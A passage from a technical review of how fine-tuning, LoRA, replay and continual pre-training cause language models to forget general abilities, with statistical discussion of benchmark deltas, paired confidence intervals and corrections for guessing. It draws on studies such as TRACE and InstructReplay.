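| PIQA | 76.22 | +0.28 | −1.03 | −0.92 |
| TyDiQA | 23.47 | +9.76 | −1.75 | +8.10 |
| BoolQ | 70.55 | +7.34 | −17.12 | +5.20 |
| Mean of all six | | −2.58 | −7.03 | −2.31 |
| Mean of the first four | | −8.14 | −5.83 | −6.78 |

The means across all six tests are the published General Ability Deltas. *TRACE* does not report the means across the first four, which are calculated from the rows above.

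LoRA looks by far the most damaging method over all six tests but the least damaging over the four that this reference covers. The ranking reverses because scores on the other two, TyDiQA and BoolQ, rose when training adjusted all the weights and fell with LoRA. The same thing happens with the smaller Vicuna model, where training all the weights gives −2.77 over six tests and −6.84 over four, while LoRA gives −5.31 and −6.01. For the other three models, LoRA does better than plain training of all the weights on either set of tests.

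(For the smaller Vicuna model with LoRA, the published mean is −5.13, but the six published scores give −5.31. For the larger one it is −6.18, and the scores give −6.81. In both cases two digits seem to have changed places.)

Neither set of tests is the correct one. TyDiQA measures a real ability, and a company with customers in several languages would be right to count it. But an average lets a nine-point gain on multilingual questions cancel a nine-point loss in arithmetic. Whether the gain makes up for the loss depends on what people will use the model for, so a reader needs the separate scores as well as the mean.

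The tests also use different scales. TyDiQA is scored by F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one and penalises extra words. Wang and colleagues think TyDiQA scores rose because the stream includes Chinese and German. Another possible reason is that the stream taught the models to answer briefly, which would raise F1 and lower GSM8K. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

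General Ability Delta also does not measure how well the model learned the new tasks. At the end of the stream, the smaller Llama 2 model averaged 48.7 on the eight tasks when training adjusted all its weights, and 12.7 with LoRA. LoRA's smaller loss over four tests therefore came with much poorer learning of the new tasks.

### Which tests fell

When training adjusted all the weights, GSM8K scores fell from between 24% and 43% to between 2% and 4% across the five models, even though the prompts included eight solved examples with written working. PIQA scores changed by less than two points in every model. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 and 1.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Vicuna models, but by 12.7 and 18.2 points in the 13-billion-parameter ones. BIG-Bench Hard scores fell by 4 to 30 points in four models and rose slightly in Baichuan 2.

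Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models forget more facts and reasoning. On GSM8K, this is partly because the larger models started with higher scores and every model ended near zero. That explanation does not apply to MMLU, where even the lowest final score was well above chance.

The larger Llama 2 model has the largest fall on GSM8K, but it is unclear whether the fall is about 27 points or 41. In the October 2023 text of *TRACE*, the abstract gives a fall from 28.8% to 2%, while the results table gives one from 43.14% to 2.12%. The published mean for that model, −13.32, agrees with the table, so Wang and colleagues probably used 43.14%.

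They also tracked BIG-Bench Hard after each task. The score rose after the school science questions, whose answers in the training data include an explanation. It fell after the other tasks, including the two sets of arithmetic problems, which involve reasoning but have only a number as the answer.

This led them to add written reasoning to every task. GPT-4 wrote a line of reasoning for each training example, and they checked its conclusions against the known answers. They also checked 100 examples by hand and approved 94. They then trained the smaller Llama 2 model on 500 of these examples per task. It scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than the model trained in the ordinary way, and 13.2 points higher than the one trained with replay. It also did better on BIG-Bench Hard and scored about the same on the other four tests.

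The reasoning may not explain the whole benefit, because Wang and colleagues note that using fewer examples and training steps also limits the damage. Still, the result is consistent with the much lower GSM8K score that Cobbe and colleagues got by training a model to give only final answers.

### How much of a change is chance

Some score changes are too small to be evidence of forgetting. Suppose a model solves 923 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems before adaptation and 903 after it. It fails 100 problems it solved before and solves 80 that it previously failed, so its score drops from 70.0% to 68.5%.

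The result has sampling error even though the model took exactly the same test twice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger set that the test's writers could have used. The company wants to know about the model's arithmetic in general, and another 1,319 problems of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error estimates how much results would typically vary from one such draw to another.

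The simplest method takes the standard error of each score separately and combines the two. For a score $S$ on $N$ questions it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{before}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{after}}^2}$$

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the interval for the change is −1.5 ± 3.5 points.

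This method ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Most problems that were easy for the starting model are still easy for the adapted one, and these say nothing about the difference. Miller recommends a paired analysis, which takes the change on each question (−1, 0 or +1) and works out the standard error of those changes. If $L$ is the number of questions lost and $G$ the number gained,

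$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{L + G - \frac{(G-L)^2}{N}}$$

In the example this is $\sqrt{179.7}/1319$, or 1.0 points. The interval narrows to 2.0 points on either side, from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 0.5. It still includes zero, so the drop is not statistically significant.

The same net loss can be convincing or not, depending on how many answers changed.

| Lost | Gained | Net change | 95% interval |
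|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −1.5 points | −2.2 to −0.9 |
| 100 | 80 | −1.5 points | −3.5 to +0.5 |
| 300 | 280 | −1.5 points | −5.1 to +2.1 |

A reader who has only the two percentages cannot tell these cases apart and must use the wider, unpaired interval. That interval is still narrow enough to detect the large changes in *TRACE*. The smaller Llama 2 model's score fell 22.59 points on GSM8K, with an unpaired interval of about ±2.6 points. Its MMLU score changed by −0.13 points, with an interval of about ±1.2, so that change was not detectable.

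Paired intervals can still be too narrow, because the formula assumes that questions are independent and tests often include related ones, such as several questions about the same passage. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. AGIEval has the same problem, since it includes reading passages with several questions each and logic questions that appear in both Chinese and English. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation programs report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the example, the real interval would extend 3.3 to 5 points on either side.

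Frequent testing also produces false alarms, as with the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. If a company runs five tests after each of eight rounds, about two of the 40 comparisons will look significant at the 95% level even if the model never changed. Researchers can require stronger evidence from each comparison or test all model versions together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) takes the second approach, using repeated-measures analysis of variance, which gives the same result as the paired test when there are only two versions.

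### "No significant drop" is not "no drop"

Papers on forgetting often need to show that no forgetting occurred, and a significance test is poorly suited to this. In the example, the drop of 1.5 points was not significant, but the interval included a drop of three points, so the result is consistent with both no forgetting and a noticeable amount of it.

Small tests make the problem worse. If a model answers 100 questions before and after adaptation, and afterward gets 10 wrong that it had right and 4 right that it had wrong, its score drops by six points, with a 95% confidence interval from −13 to +1. A researcher could truthfully report no significant drop, and using fewer questions makes that easier.

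The claim that the company needs is "no drop larger than $x$", where $x$ is the largest loss it could accept. To support it, the whole range of plausible changes has to lie above $-x$. Only the lower end matters here, so the usual test goes 1.645 standard errors down from the measured change instead of 1.96:

$$\text{measured change} - 1.645 \times \text{SE} > -x$$

In the example, the left side is −3.2 points, so the company can rule out a drop of four points but not a drop of two. It must choose $x$ before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick 3.3 and claim success.

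The number of questions limits how small $x$ can be. Suppose that 14% of answers change, as in the example, with equal numbers of losses and gains. GSM8K could rule out drops of more than 1.7 points, and MMLU, with its 14,042 questions, drops of more than 0.5 points. A set of 285 MMLU questions could rule out only drops of more than 3.6 points.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such bounds in advance and also tests its procedure by comparing two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The company could likewise run its starting model twice. If the two runs seem to show forgetting, the measurement is at fault.

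### Questions lost and questions gained

The counts of lost and gained questions also matter because a test score can stay level while the model forgets some things and learns others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Jackson Harmon and colleagues argue that these changes don't cancel out, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count lost and gained questions separately. They call the share of questions gained "backward transfer", which differs from the quantity Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined under that name.

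The argument against letting gains offset losses is strongest for tests of facts. Each MMLU question about anatomy tests a particular fact, and a doctor who needs that fact isn't helped if the model knows a different one. GSM8K problems are closer to interchangeable samples of one skill. If a model starts failing 30 problems and starts solving 30 others of the same difficulty, its arithmetic may be just as good as before.

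Some of the lost questions were never known in the first place. Two models that both guess at random on two-option questions would appear to show 25% forgetting, because half the first model's guesses are right and the second gets half of those wrong. Harmon and colleagues correct for this. If the model has accuracy $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ after it, and each question has $n$ options, then the corrected share of lost questions is

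$$F = \frac{L}{N} - \frac{1-a_0}{n-1}\,(1-a_1)$$

or zero if this is negative. The fraction estimates how many questions the model got right by luck, since a guesser gets one answer right for every $n-1$ it gets wrong. The formula then assumes that these lucky answers turn wrong as often as the adapted model is wrong in general.

Harmon and colleagues give the example of a four-option test on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70% and 10% of questions are lost. They give the corrected figure as about 6%, but their formula gives 8%, because the correction is 0.2 ÷ 3 × 0.3, or 2%.

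The correction can also be too small. Suppose training changes nothing, and the model knows the same 73.3% of the questions before and after but guesses the rest afresh each time. Its accuracy is 80% both times. By luck alone, it answers 5% of the questions correctly before training and incorrectly after. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, leaving 3.7 points of apparent forgetting, because three quarters of the guesses that were right the first time are wrong the second time, while the formula subtracts as if only a fifth were.

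Real models seem to repeat many of their guesses, which makes this error smaller. Harmon and colleagues measured 1.3% forgetting in INTELLECT-2, a model that barely changed in its last stage of training, whereas fresh guessing would have produced about 3%. They also ran every test at least three times and made a second estimate using only questions on which two runs agreed, with broadly the same result.

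Their study covers nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after some stage of training, on tests including MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and PIQA. They call forgetting below 10% low and forgetting above 20% high. Here are five of the pairs, with all figures corrected for guessing.

| Model after training | Kind of training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, 32 billion parameters | further reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 1.4% |
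| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | continual pre-training on code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | continual pre-training on mathematics | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| OpenMath2, 8 billion | large-scale training on mathematical reasoning | 28.8% | 4.2% |

The correction subtracts the same amount from the losses and the gains, so the difference between the two columns is roughly the change in the ordinary score. Llama 3.1 Instruct improved by about half a point overall, yet it lost more than a tenth of the questions. Qwen2.5-Coder lost 9.5% and gained 9.7% on a group of logic tests, mostly from BIG-Bench Hard, so an average would have shown almost no change.

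A doctor or lawyer who relied on a model like this for certain answers could find them wrong after an update that left the scores unchanged. Comparing answers item by item would reveal the loss, but not whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden. In tests by Harmon and colleagues, for example, some models specialised in code put their answers inside Python programs.

### Counting only the losses

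A simpler way to stop gains from cancelling losses is to ignore the gains when averaging over tests. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, do this with two measures. If $d_i$ is the number of points the model lost on test $i$, which is negative when it improved, then

$$\text{mean decline} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(0, d_i), \qquad \text{largest decline} = \max(0, d_1, \dots, d_M)$$

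They fine-tuned three small chat models on 9,600 questions and answers from either engineering or biomedicine, which gives six cases. Their general tests were MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, a mathematics test, a coding test, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing only in lower case. The mean decline was 28.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.4 points with their method, which also trains the model to stay close to its original answers to general instructions.

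The overall drop of 28.1 points averages two very different results. MMLU, which was scored by probability, fell by 0.4 points on average, while the four tests that required a written answer fell by 35. The models had begun to answer very briefly, and their typical reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Similarly, in *TRACE*, GSM8K scores collapsed while PIQA, scored by probability, held steady. Including more tests like MMLU in the mean would have made the same models look much less damaged.

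The mean decline also leaves out improvements. In the biomedical case, Qwen3-4B had a mean decline of only 0.17 points with the new method, but it gained 7.8 points on BIG-Bench Hard and about 3 each on mathematics and coding, and its plain average change was +2.8. Those gains would matter to someone choosing between two methods with equally small declines.

Noise also raises the mean decline. An unchanged model's scores still move a little in both directions, and this measure counts only the falls. Shi and colleagues used small sets of questions to save time: 285 from MMLU, 270 from BIG-Bench Hard, 120 from IFEval, 100 in mathematics and 64 in coding. If 14% of answers changed at random, with no real loss, the expected mean decline would be about 1.3 points. Chance may therefore account for much of the 2.4-point decline they report for their method, but it could not account for much of the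 28.1-point decline for ordinary fine-tuning.

The largest decline on any one benchmark shows damage that an average obscures. After Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned with LoRA on the biomedical questions, the mean decline was 10.4 points. Nearly all of it came from a 42-point drop in coding and a ten-point drop on IFEval. Scores on MMLU, mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard rose.

The largest decline doesn't reflect the other tests, so a model that lost 20 points on one test looks the same as a model that lost 20 on all five. It also tends to come from the smallest and noisiest test. With the new method, SmolLM3's largest decline was 10.9 points in both fields, each time on the coding test, where it amounted to seven problems out of 64. Adding tests can raise the largest decline but never lower it, so papers that use different numbers of tests are hard to compare.

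Applied to the smaller Llama 2 model in *TRACE*, the measures disagree about which training method did the least harm.

| Measure | All weights | LoRA | All weights with replay | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change, six tests | −2.58 | −7.03 | −2.31 | replay |
| Mean change, four tests | −8.14 | −5.83 | −6.78 | LoRA |
| Mean decline, six tests | 5.47 | 7.03 | 4.60 | replay |
| Largest decline, six tests | 22.59 | 17.12 | 23.05 | LoRA |

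Replay has the smallest average loss across the six tests, but LoRA has the smallest worst loss on any single test. The difference in average loss between replay and plain training is 0.27 points, which is small enough to be chance.

Shi and colleagues checked whether their conclusion depended on such choices. They scored each method by how much it learned minus its mean decline, then repeated the comparison, letting gains offset losses. Their method came first in all six cases both times, but its smallest lead shrank from 1.74 points to 0.55, so a closer result could easily have changed.

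They also trained their method and its two strongest rivals three times in every case, changing only the random elements of the training and the order of the examples. In one case the change in MMLU was −4.6 points in two runs and −0.4 in the third. An interval computed from a single adapted model does not include this variation, because it measures only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A company that adapts its model once can measure how much that model lost, but comparing two training methods requires several runs of each.

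## What the checks have found under different ways of adapting a model

In *TRACE*, training all the weights on eight tasks nearly wiped out GSM8K scores and usually lowered BIG-Bench Hard scores, while PIQA scores hardly changed and MMLU scores held steady in the smaller models. Most later studies, which used other models, data and methods, show the same pattern, though a few clearly don't.

### Continual pre-training on new text

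Atreya and colleagues updated Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with text newer than its original training data. The Wikipedia text consisted of sentences that had changed between November 2023 and January 2024. The code came from GitHub repositories created after July 2024. They trained one version of the model only on new text and two others with replay, in which old text made up a fifth of every batch.

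Uniform replay picks old examples at random. Scheduled replay picks them using SuperMemo-2, an algorithm that spaces out reviews for human learners. Each time an example comes up, the program scores the model from 0 to 5 on how well it predicts the text. An example that scores below 3 comes back at the next step. One that keeps scoring 4 comes back after 1 step, then 6 steps later, then 15, then 38. The program schedules new examples the same way.

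| Test | Starting model | New text only | Uniform replay | Scheduled replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.5% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 53.9% | 44.3% | 8.4% | 52.6% |
| GSM8K | 77.6% | 38.8% | 6.8% | 76.7% |

PIQA also fell when the model saw only new text, though by less than GSM8K. After scheduled replay it stood at 74.3%.

The model that saw only new text lost half its GSM8K score, and its accuracy on questions about the new Wikipedia facts rose by less than three points, to 42.4%. With 500 questions, that gain could be chance. Uniform replay brought no gain on the new facts.

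Rehearsing old text at random did more harm than not rehearsing it. Atreya and colleagues suggest that it may interfere with the computation behind reasoning, but they say they have no direct evidence. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program found no usable answer in many replies, as a score of 8.4% on BIG-Bench Hard suggests, since guessing earns about 25%. In the EleutherAI harness, which they used, models normally write out their answers to BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K. On MMLU, the program compares the probabilities of the answer letters, so it needs no written answer. That would explain why MMLU dropped by only 7.5 points.

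Atreya and colleagues trained one model per condition. They argue that the collapse is unlikely to be a fluke of a single run because it appears on two independent tests. But if both tests depend on written answers, one change in how the model writes would lower both scores, so the second collapse would add little evidence.

The amount of replay also makes the gap between the two schedules hard to explain. One pass over the 31,729 new Wikipedia examples has room for only about 7,900 old ones, a quarter of the old collection, so either schedule has few chances to space out repeated reviews. The choice of old examples alone seems unlikely to have moved BIG-Bench Hard from 8% to 53%. Training several models under each schedule and reading their replies would help explain the gap.

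In the same comparison on TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, the GSM8K score was about 3%, so there was almost nothing to lose, and PIQA stayed between 72% and 74% under every method. Someone who tested only this model might conclude that all the methods were equally safe.

The evidence on AGIEval comes from an older and much larger model, Llama 3 70B Instruct. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* describes how the company Arcee AI trained it on listed companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, adding about one token of general web text for every 70 tokens of filings. After 20 billion tokens, scores had fallen on AGIEval, BIG-bench, TruthfulQA (a test of resistance to common misconceptions) and a group of seven tests that includes PIQA.

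Scores fell most on AGIEval and on the group of seven tests that includes PIQA, and less on BIG-bench, which is the reverse of what *TRACE* would suggest. The comparison is loose because BIG-bench is not the same as BIG-Bench Hard. Arcee also shows the scores only in a bar chart and averages the seven tests together, so PIQA's own score may have fallen more or less than the group's average.

During the same training, the model got better at predicting general text, including code, mathematics pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia. The Arcee team concluded that the model had kept its general knowledge but lost some of its ability to follow instructions. This is plausible for a chat model further trained on 20 billion tokens of company filings. But some of the loss probably has another cause, because the harness normally scores the tests in the PIQA group by comparing the probabilities of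 the supplied answers, which requires little instruction-following.

### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

Many papers report that fine-tuning a model on one subject badly damages its general abilities. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that much of this damage comes from running supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at too high a learning rate. They point out that the earlier studies often used rates of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or $2 \times 10^{-5}$, whereas they tried $10^{-6}$.

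Their main training set, MedCalc, has 10,100 examples in which the model reads a short patient note and calculates a clinical score. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B on it. The general score is the average of GSM8K, IFEval and the coding test HumanEval. Gemma's average leaves out HumanEval, on which Gemma was weak from the start. The following figures are averages over the three models.

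| Method | MedCalc, low rate | General, low rate | MedCalc, higher rate | General, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4% | 69.2% | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| Less weight on unlikely tokens (TALR) | 50.1% | 71.7% | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| LoRA | 18.1% | 49.0% | 26.6% | 48.3% |
| Averaging with the starting weights | 19.8% | 72.7% | 40.1% | 64.4% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the lower learning rate gave a score 2.4 points lower on MedCalc than the higher rate, but 31 points higher on the general tests. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning does not always do severe harm, though the lower rate may still do some. For Gemma, mixing the adapted weights with the starting weights gave a general score of 76%, compared with 67% for ordinary fine-tuning at the lower rate, so the lower rate probably reduced Gemma's general score by several points.

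Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Suppose training must improve the model's prediction of the new text by a fixed amount $\Delta_\star$. Under certain assumptions, they prove that its prediction of general text gets worse by at most

$$k_1\,\Delta_\star + k_2\,\Delta_\star^2\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the bound allows some forgetting even at the lowest rate. It is also only an upper limit, and it concerns how well the model predicts text, not how many GSM8K problems it solves.

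The constants depend mostly on "hard" tokens, the words and numbers to which the model gives a very low probability, such as an unfamiliar conversion factor. TALR therefore multiplies the training loss on each token by $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the token's probability under the model. If $\tau$ is 1, a token with a probability of 90% keeps 90% of its loss and one with a probability of 5% keeps only 5%. With $\tau$ fixed at 1, Qwen3 4B reached only 21.7% on MedCalc at the higher rate, compared with 57.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, because it learned too little from the tokens that carried the new knowledge. TALR now adjusts $\tau$ for each batch, and with this change it recovered about 12 of the 31 lost points at the higher rate.

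The best learning rate depends on the task. When Lin and colleagues taught mathematics to DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a programming model, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ worked best and a tenth of that rate held back learning. A low rate can also require longer training, as it did for Gemma, which reached its best MedCalc score only around the twelfth pass through the data.

A second study, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), found a greater drawback to a low learning rate when Qwen3 4B learned Galician, a language of north-western Spain. The win rate in the table compares the adapted model's Galician with the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement. The other columns show changes in points. FINCH, the paper's own method, adjusts the learning rate to the training loss.

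| Method | Win rate | MMLU | IFEval | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.0% | −10.4 | −25.1 | −10.0 | −11.6 |
| Same, low learning rate | 77.5% | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −2.4 |
| LoRA | 90.5% | −2.1 | −45.6 | −10.8 | +5.1 |
| FINCH | 90.0% | −5.1 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −2.7 |

The low rate preserved scores on every test but lowered the win rate by 11.5 points, a much larger loss than on MedCalc. The table also shows that a method can lower some scores much more than others. LoRA lowered MMLU by about two points and IFEval by 46, while FINCH lowered MMLU more than any other test and left IFEval unchanged.

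MMLU and PIQA scores appear to depend less on the learning rate than GSM8K scores do. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues measured general ability as the average of five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and PIQA. The higher learning rate reduced this average less than it reduced the one that included GSM8K and coding. Lin and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice tests are easier because they require only a short answer, not a long chain of reasoning.

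Losses can also differ widely between subjects within one multiple-choice test. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) gives results by subject on MMLU-Pro for Llama 3 8B Instruct after fine-tuning on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics problems. Engineering fell by 12.0%, physics by 5.7% and chemistry by 5.4%, but history fell by 0.3% and biology by 0.4%. Mathematics fell by only 0.9%, perhaps because the fine-tuning data was mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B also lost most in engineering, chemistry and physics. Law needs little calculation, unlike those three subjects, but still fell by 3.7%. Llama's average loss across the 14 subjects is about 2.7%, far below its loss in engineering.

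One of Lin and colleagues' results is difficult to reconcile with *TRACE*. They trained models to judge whether a product matches a shopper's search, either with written reasoning or with the bare label. With bare labels, the higher learning rate worked about as well as the lower one, which they attribute to the smaller number of hard tokens. In *TRACE*, models scored much higher on GSM8K when their training answers included written reasoning. Neither experiment isolates the effect of written reasoning, since *TRACE* also used fewer examples when it added the reasoning, and Lin and colleagues averaged GSM8K with two other tests.

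A loss of general ability can also make the new skill less useful. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points on general abilities such as following instructions and understanding several languages. In one case, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy in mathematics from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about answer format, so its replies would be unusable for someone who needs both.

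### LoRA and other restricted updates

LoRA limits how a model can change, but this does not always protect its general abilities. Part of the reason is that researchers who adapt a model to a stream of tasks often add a new LoRA for each one, and all the additions act on every question. Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, try to switch off the additions that a question does not need. With $T$ tasks, an original weight matrix $W$ becomes

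$$W + \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i(x)\,A_iB_i$$

where $A_iB_i$ is the addition for task $i$. A small network called a gate reads the input $x$ and sets $a_i(x)$ between 0 and 1. Before this, methods such as O-LoRA and InfLoRA fixed every $a_i$ at 1. They tried to prevent interference by controlling the additions themselves: O-LoRA discourages overlap between them, and InfLoRA keeps each new one away from directions that mattered for earlier tasks. Liang and Li's method, GainLoRA, can be combined with either. It constrains each new gate to give values near zero on inputs from earlier tasks.

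Before training on the eight *TRACE* tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 46.1% on MMLU, 26.5% on GSM8K, 40.1% on BIG-Bench Hard and 75.4% on PIQA. The table shows how these scores changed after training, in percentage points.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | −13.3 | −13.1 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| O-LoRA with gates | −12.8 | −8.0 | −3.6 | −1.7 |
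| InfLoRA | −5.3 | −10.9 | −4.2 | −0.5 |
| InfLoRA with gates | −1.9 | −5.2 | −2.7 | −0.1 |

The gates reduced the loss on every test, but by very different amounts. With O-LoRA, they saved five points on GSM8K but only half a point on MMLU. The O-LoRA rows are the clearest exception to the pattern in *TRACE*, because MMLU fell as much as GSM8K without gates and more than GSM8K with them. The model may have lost knowledge, or training on tasks with a few fixed labels may have made it prefer certain answer letters, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

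InfLoRA with gates forgot only 0.9 points on the tasks in the stream but lost a fifth of its GSM8K score. Training constrains the gates to close on inputs from earlier tasks in the stream but not on GSM8K questions, which may explain the loss. Two of the *TRACE* tasks are also arithmetic problems with a bare number as the answer, so a GSM8K problem may well open the gates for those tasks. Liang and Li did not test whether it does.

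Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) restrict the updates further in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*. Their method, GAIN, is unrelated to GainLoRA and only multiplies rows or columns of certain weight matrices by learned factors. On GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, the factors in the simplest version stayed between 0.94 and 1.06, so training strengthened or weakened existing features only slightly.

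Yao and colleagues trained five models on seven kinds of text in turn: medical abstracts, Wikipedia, financial text, books, medical questions, passages from a word-prediction test and film reviews. They then gave the models seven general tests, including PIQA. Their table gives these results for PIQA.

| Model | Starting score | Change with GAIN | Change with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 69.2% | −1.3 | −2.6 |
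| Mistral 7B | 82.8% | −0.1 | −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.9% | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.6% | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.5% | −0.2 | −5.8 |

With GAIN, PIQA scores barely changed in the four larger models. The LoRA losses of 5.2 and 5.8 points are too large to be sampling error, since an unpaired interval for PIQA extends about 2.5 points either way. The losses of 1.5 and 1.7 points could be chance. On these models, LoRA lowered BoolQ scores more than PIQA scores, with Qwen and the largest Llama losing about 15 points on BoolQ.

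Yao and colleagues' seven tests are weak evidence for their conclusion that GAIN preserves general abilities. All seven are multiple-choice tests that can be scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives the answers, so none requires it to write out a calculation. If GAIN ruined a model's arithmetic, as training did in *TRACE*, the model could still pass all seven.

Yao and colleagues' theoretical explanation is also weaker than it sounds. They prove that multiplying by positive factors keeps a matrix's outputs within the set of directions it could already produce, and they blame LoRA's forgetting on new directions. But a square matrix of full rank can already produce every direction, so LoRA could not add a new one. A better explanation may be that GAIN's changes are small and mostly keep the matrix's strongest directions. They measured an overlap of 0.91 between the ten strongest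 directions before and after training with GAIN, against 0.53 with LoRA.

GAIN also learns somewhat less than LoRA. On GPT-2 Large, GAIN reduced perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by an average of 17.9% on each new domain, while LoRA reduced it by 21.4%. After adaptation to eight domains, the GAIN model predicted the earlier domains 12.9% better than the starting model did, while the LoRA model predicted them 17.9% worse.

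These experiments suggest that the advice to use a low learning rate has a limit, because a rate that looks safe on one domain may still do damage after several. With LoRA at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, training on a single domain did almost no harm to GPT-2's predictions of other text, but after eight domains its predictions of the earlier ones were 10.2% worse than at the start. Lin and colleagues trained each model on only one domain, so their experiments could not have shown damage that builds up over several.

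### Replay, merging and staying close to the old answers

Another approach is to keep the model near its old behaviour during training, or to move it back towards that behaviour afterwards. Arcee merged the weights of its adapted Llama with those of the original. This recovered much of the loss on AGIEval and the other general tests, and the merged model still predicted company filings better than the original did. It lost a little of the adapted model's gain in accuracy at classifying financial text.

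Averaging the weights worked less well in Lin and colleagues' experiments. At the higher learning rate, it raised the general score from 38.1% to 64.4% but lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8% to 40.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning at the lower rate scored higher on both. A company that still has its training data would therefore do well to try a lower rate before averaging, although averaging may cost less than retraining a model that took weeks to train.

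How well replay works depends heavily on what the model rehearses. Replaying earlier tasks in *TRACE* did not protect GSM8K scores, nor did uniform replay of old Wikipedia text or code. None of this material gave the model much practice in writing out arithmetic. *InstructReplay*, which rehearsed the models' own answers to general instructions, prevented most of the loss.

In a related test, Lin and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's answer probabilities away from the original ones. On Qwen2.5 3B, the results were nearly the same with and without it at all three learning rates they tried. This is weak evidence against keeping a model close to its old answers, because the penalty had a weight of only 0.001 and the training did not include a varied set of general instructions.

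### Do GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard fall first?

Most of these studies ran the general tests only at the end, so they can show which score fell furthest but not which fell earliest. Comparing point losses can also mislead when models start from different scores. On GSM8K, the Llama 2 model that used O-LoRA lost 13 points and the Llama 3.2 model trained only on new text lost 39, but each lost half of its starting score.

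It is fairer to ask how much of its margin above chance a model lost:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

The table below assumes chance scores of 25% on MMLU, zero on GSM8K and about 25% on BIG-Bench Hard. The shares come from published scores, some of which appear in earlier sections.

| Study and training | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
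|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACE*, smaller Llama 2, all weights | 1% | 87% | 66% |
| *TRACE*, smaller Llama 2, LoRA | 20% | 44% | 43% |
| Liang and Li, O-LoRA | 63% | 49% | 33% |
| Liang and Li, O-LoRA with gates | 61% | 30% | 24% |
| Liang and Li, InfLoRA | 25% | 41% | 28% |
| Liang and Li, InfLoRA with gates | 9% | 20% | 18% |
| Atreya and colleagues, new text only | 19% | 50% | 33% |
| Atreya and colleagues, uniform replay | 23% | 91% | below chance |
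| Ren and colleagues, eight tasks in sequence | below chance | not tested | 71% |

GSM8K scores fell by a larger share than MMLU scores in six of the eight rows that include both, and the two exceptions both use O-LoRA. BIG-Bench Hard scores also fell more than MMLU scores in six rows, though by only three points for InfLoRA. BIG-Bench Hard is a less reliable warning than GSM8K. In *TRACE*, the Baichuan 2 model improved slightly on it while its GSM8K score collapsed.

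PIQA scores usually changed least. They lost at most 10% of their margin above 50% in Liang and Li's four models, and 18% in the largest Llama in Yao and colleagues' study when adapted with LoRA. But in Ren and colleagues' study, PIQA lost 70% of its margin, about the same as BIG-Bench Hard.

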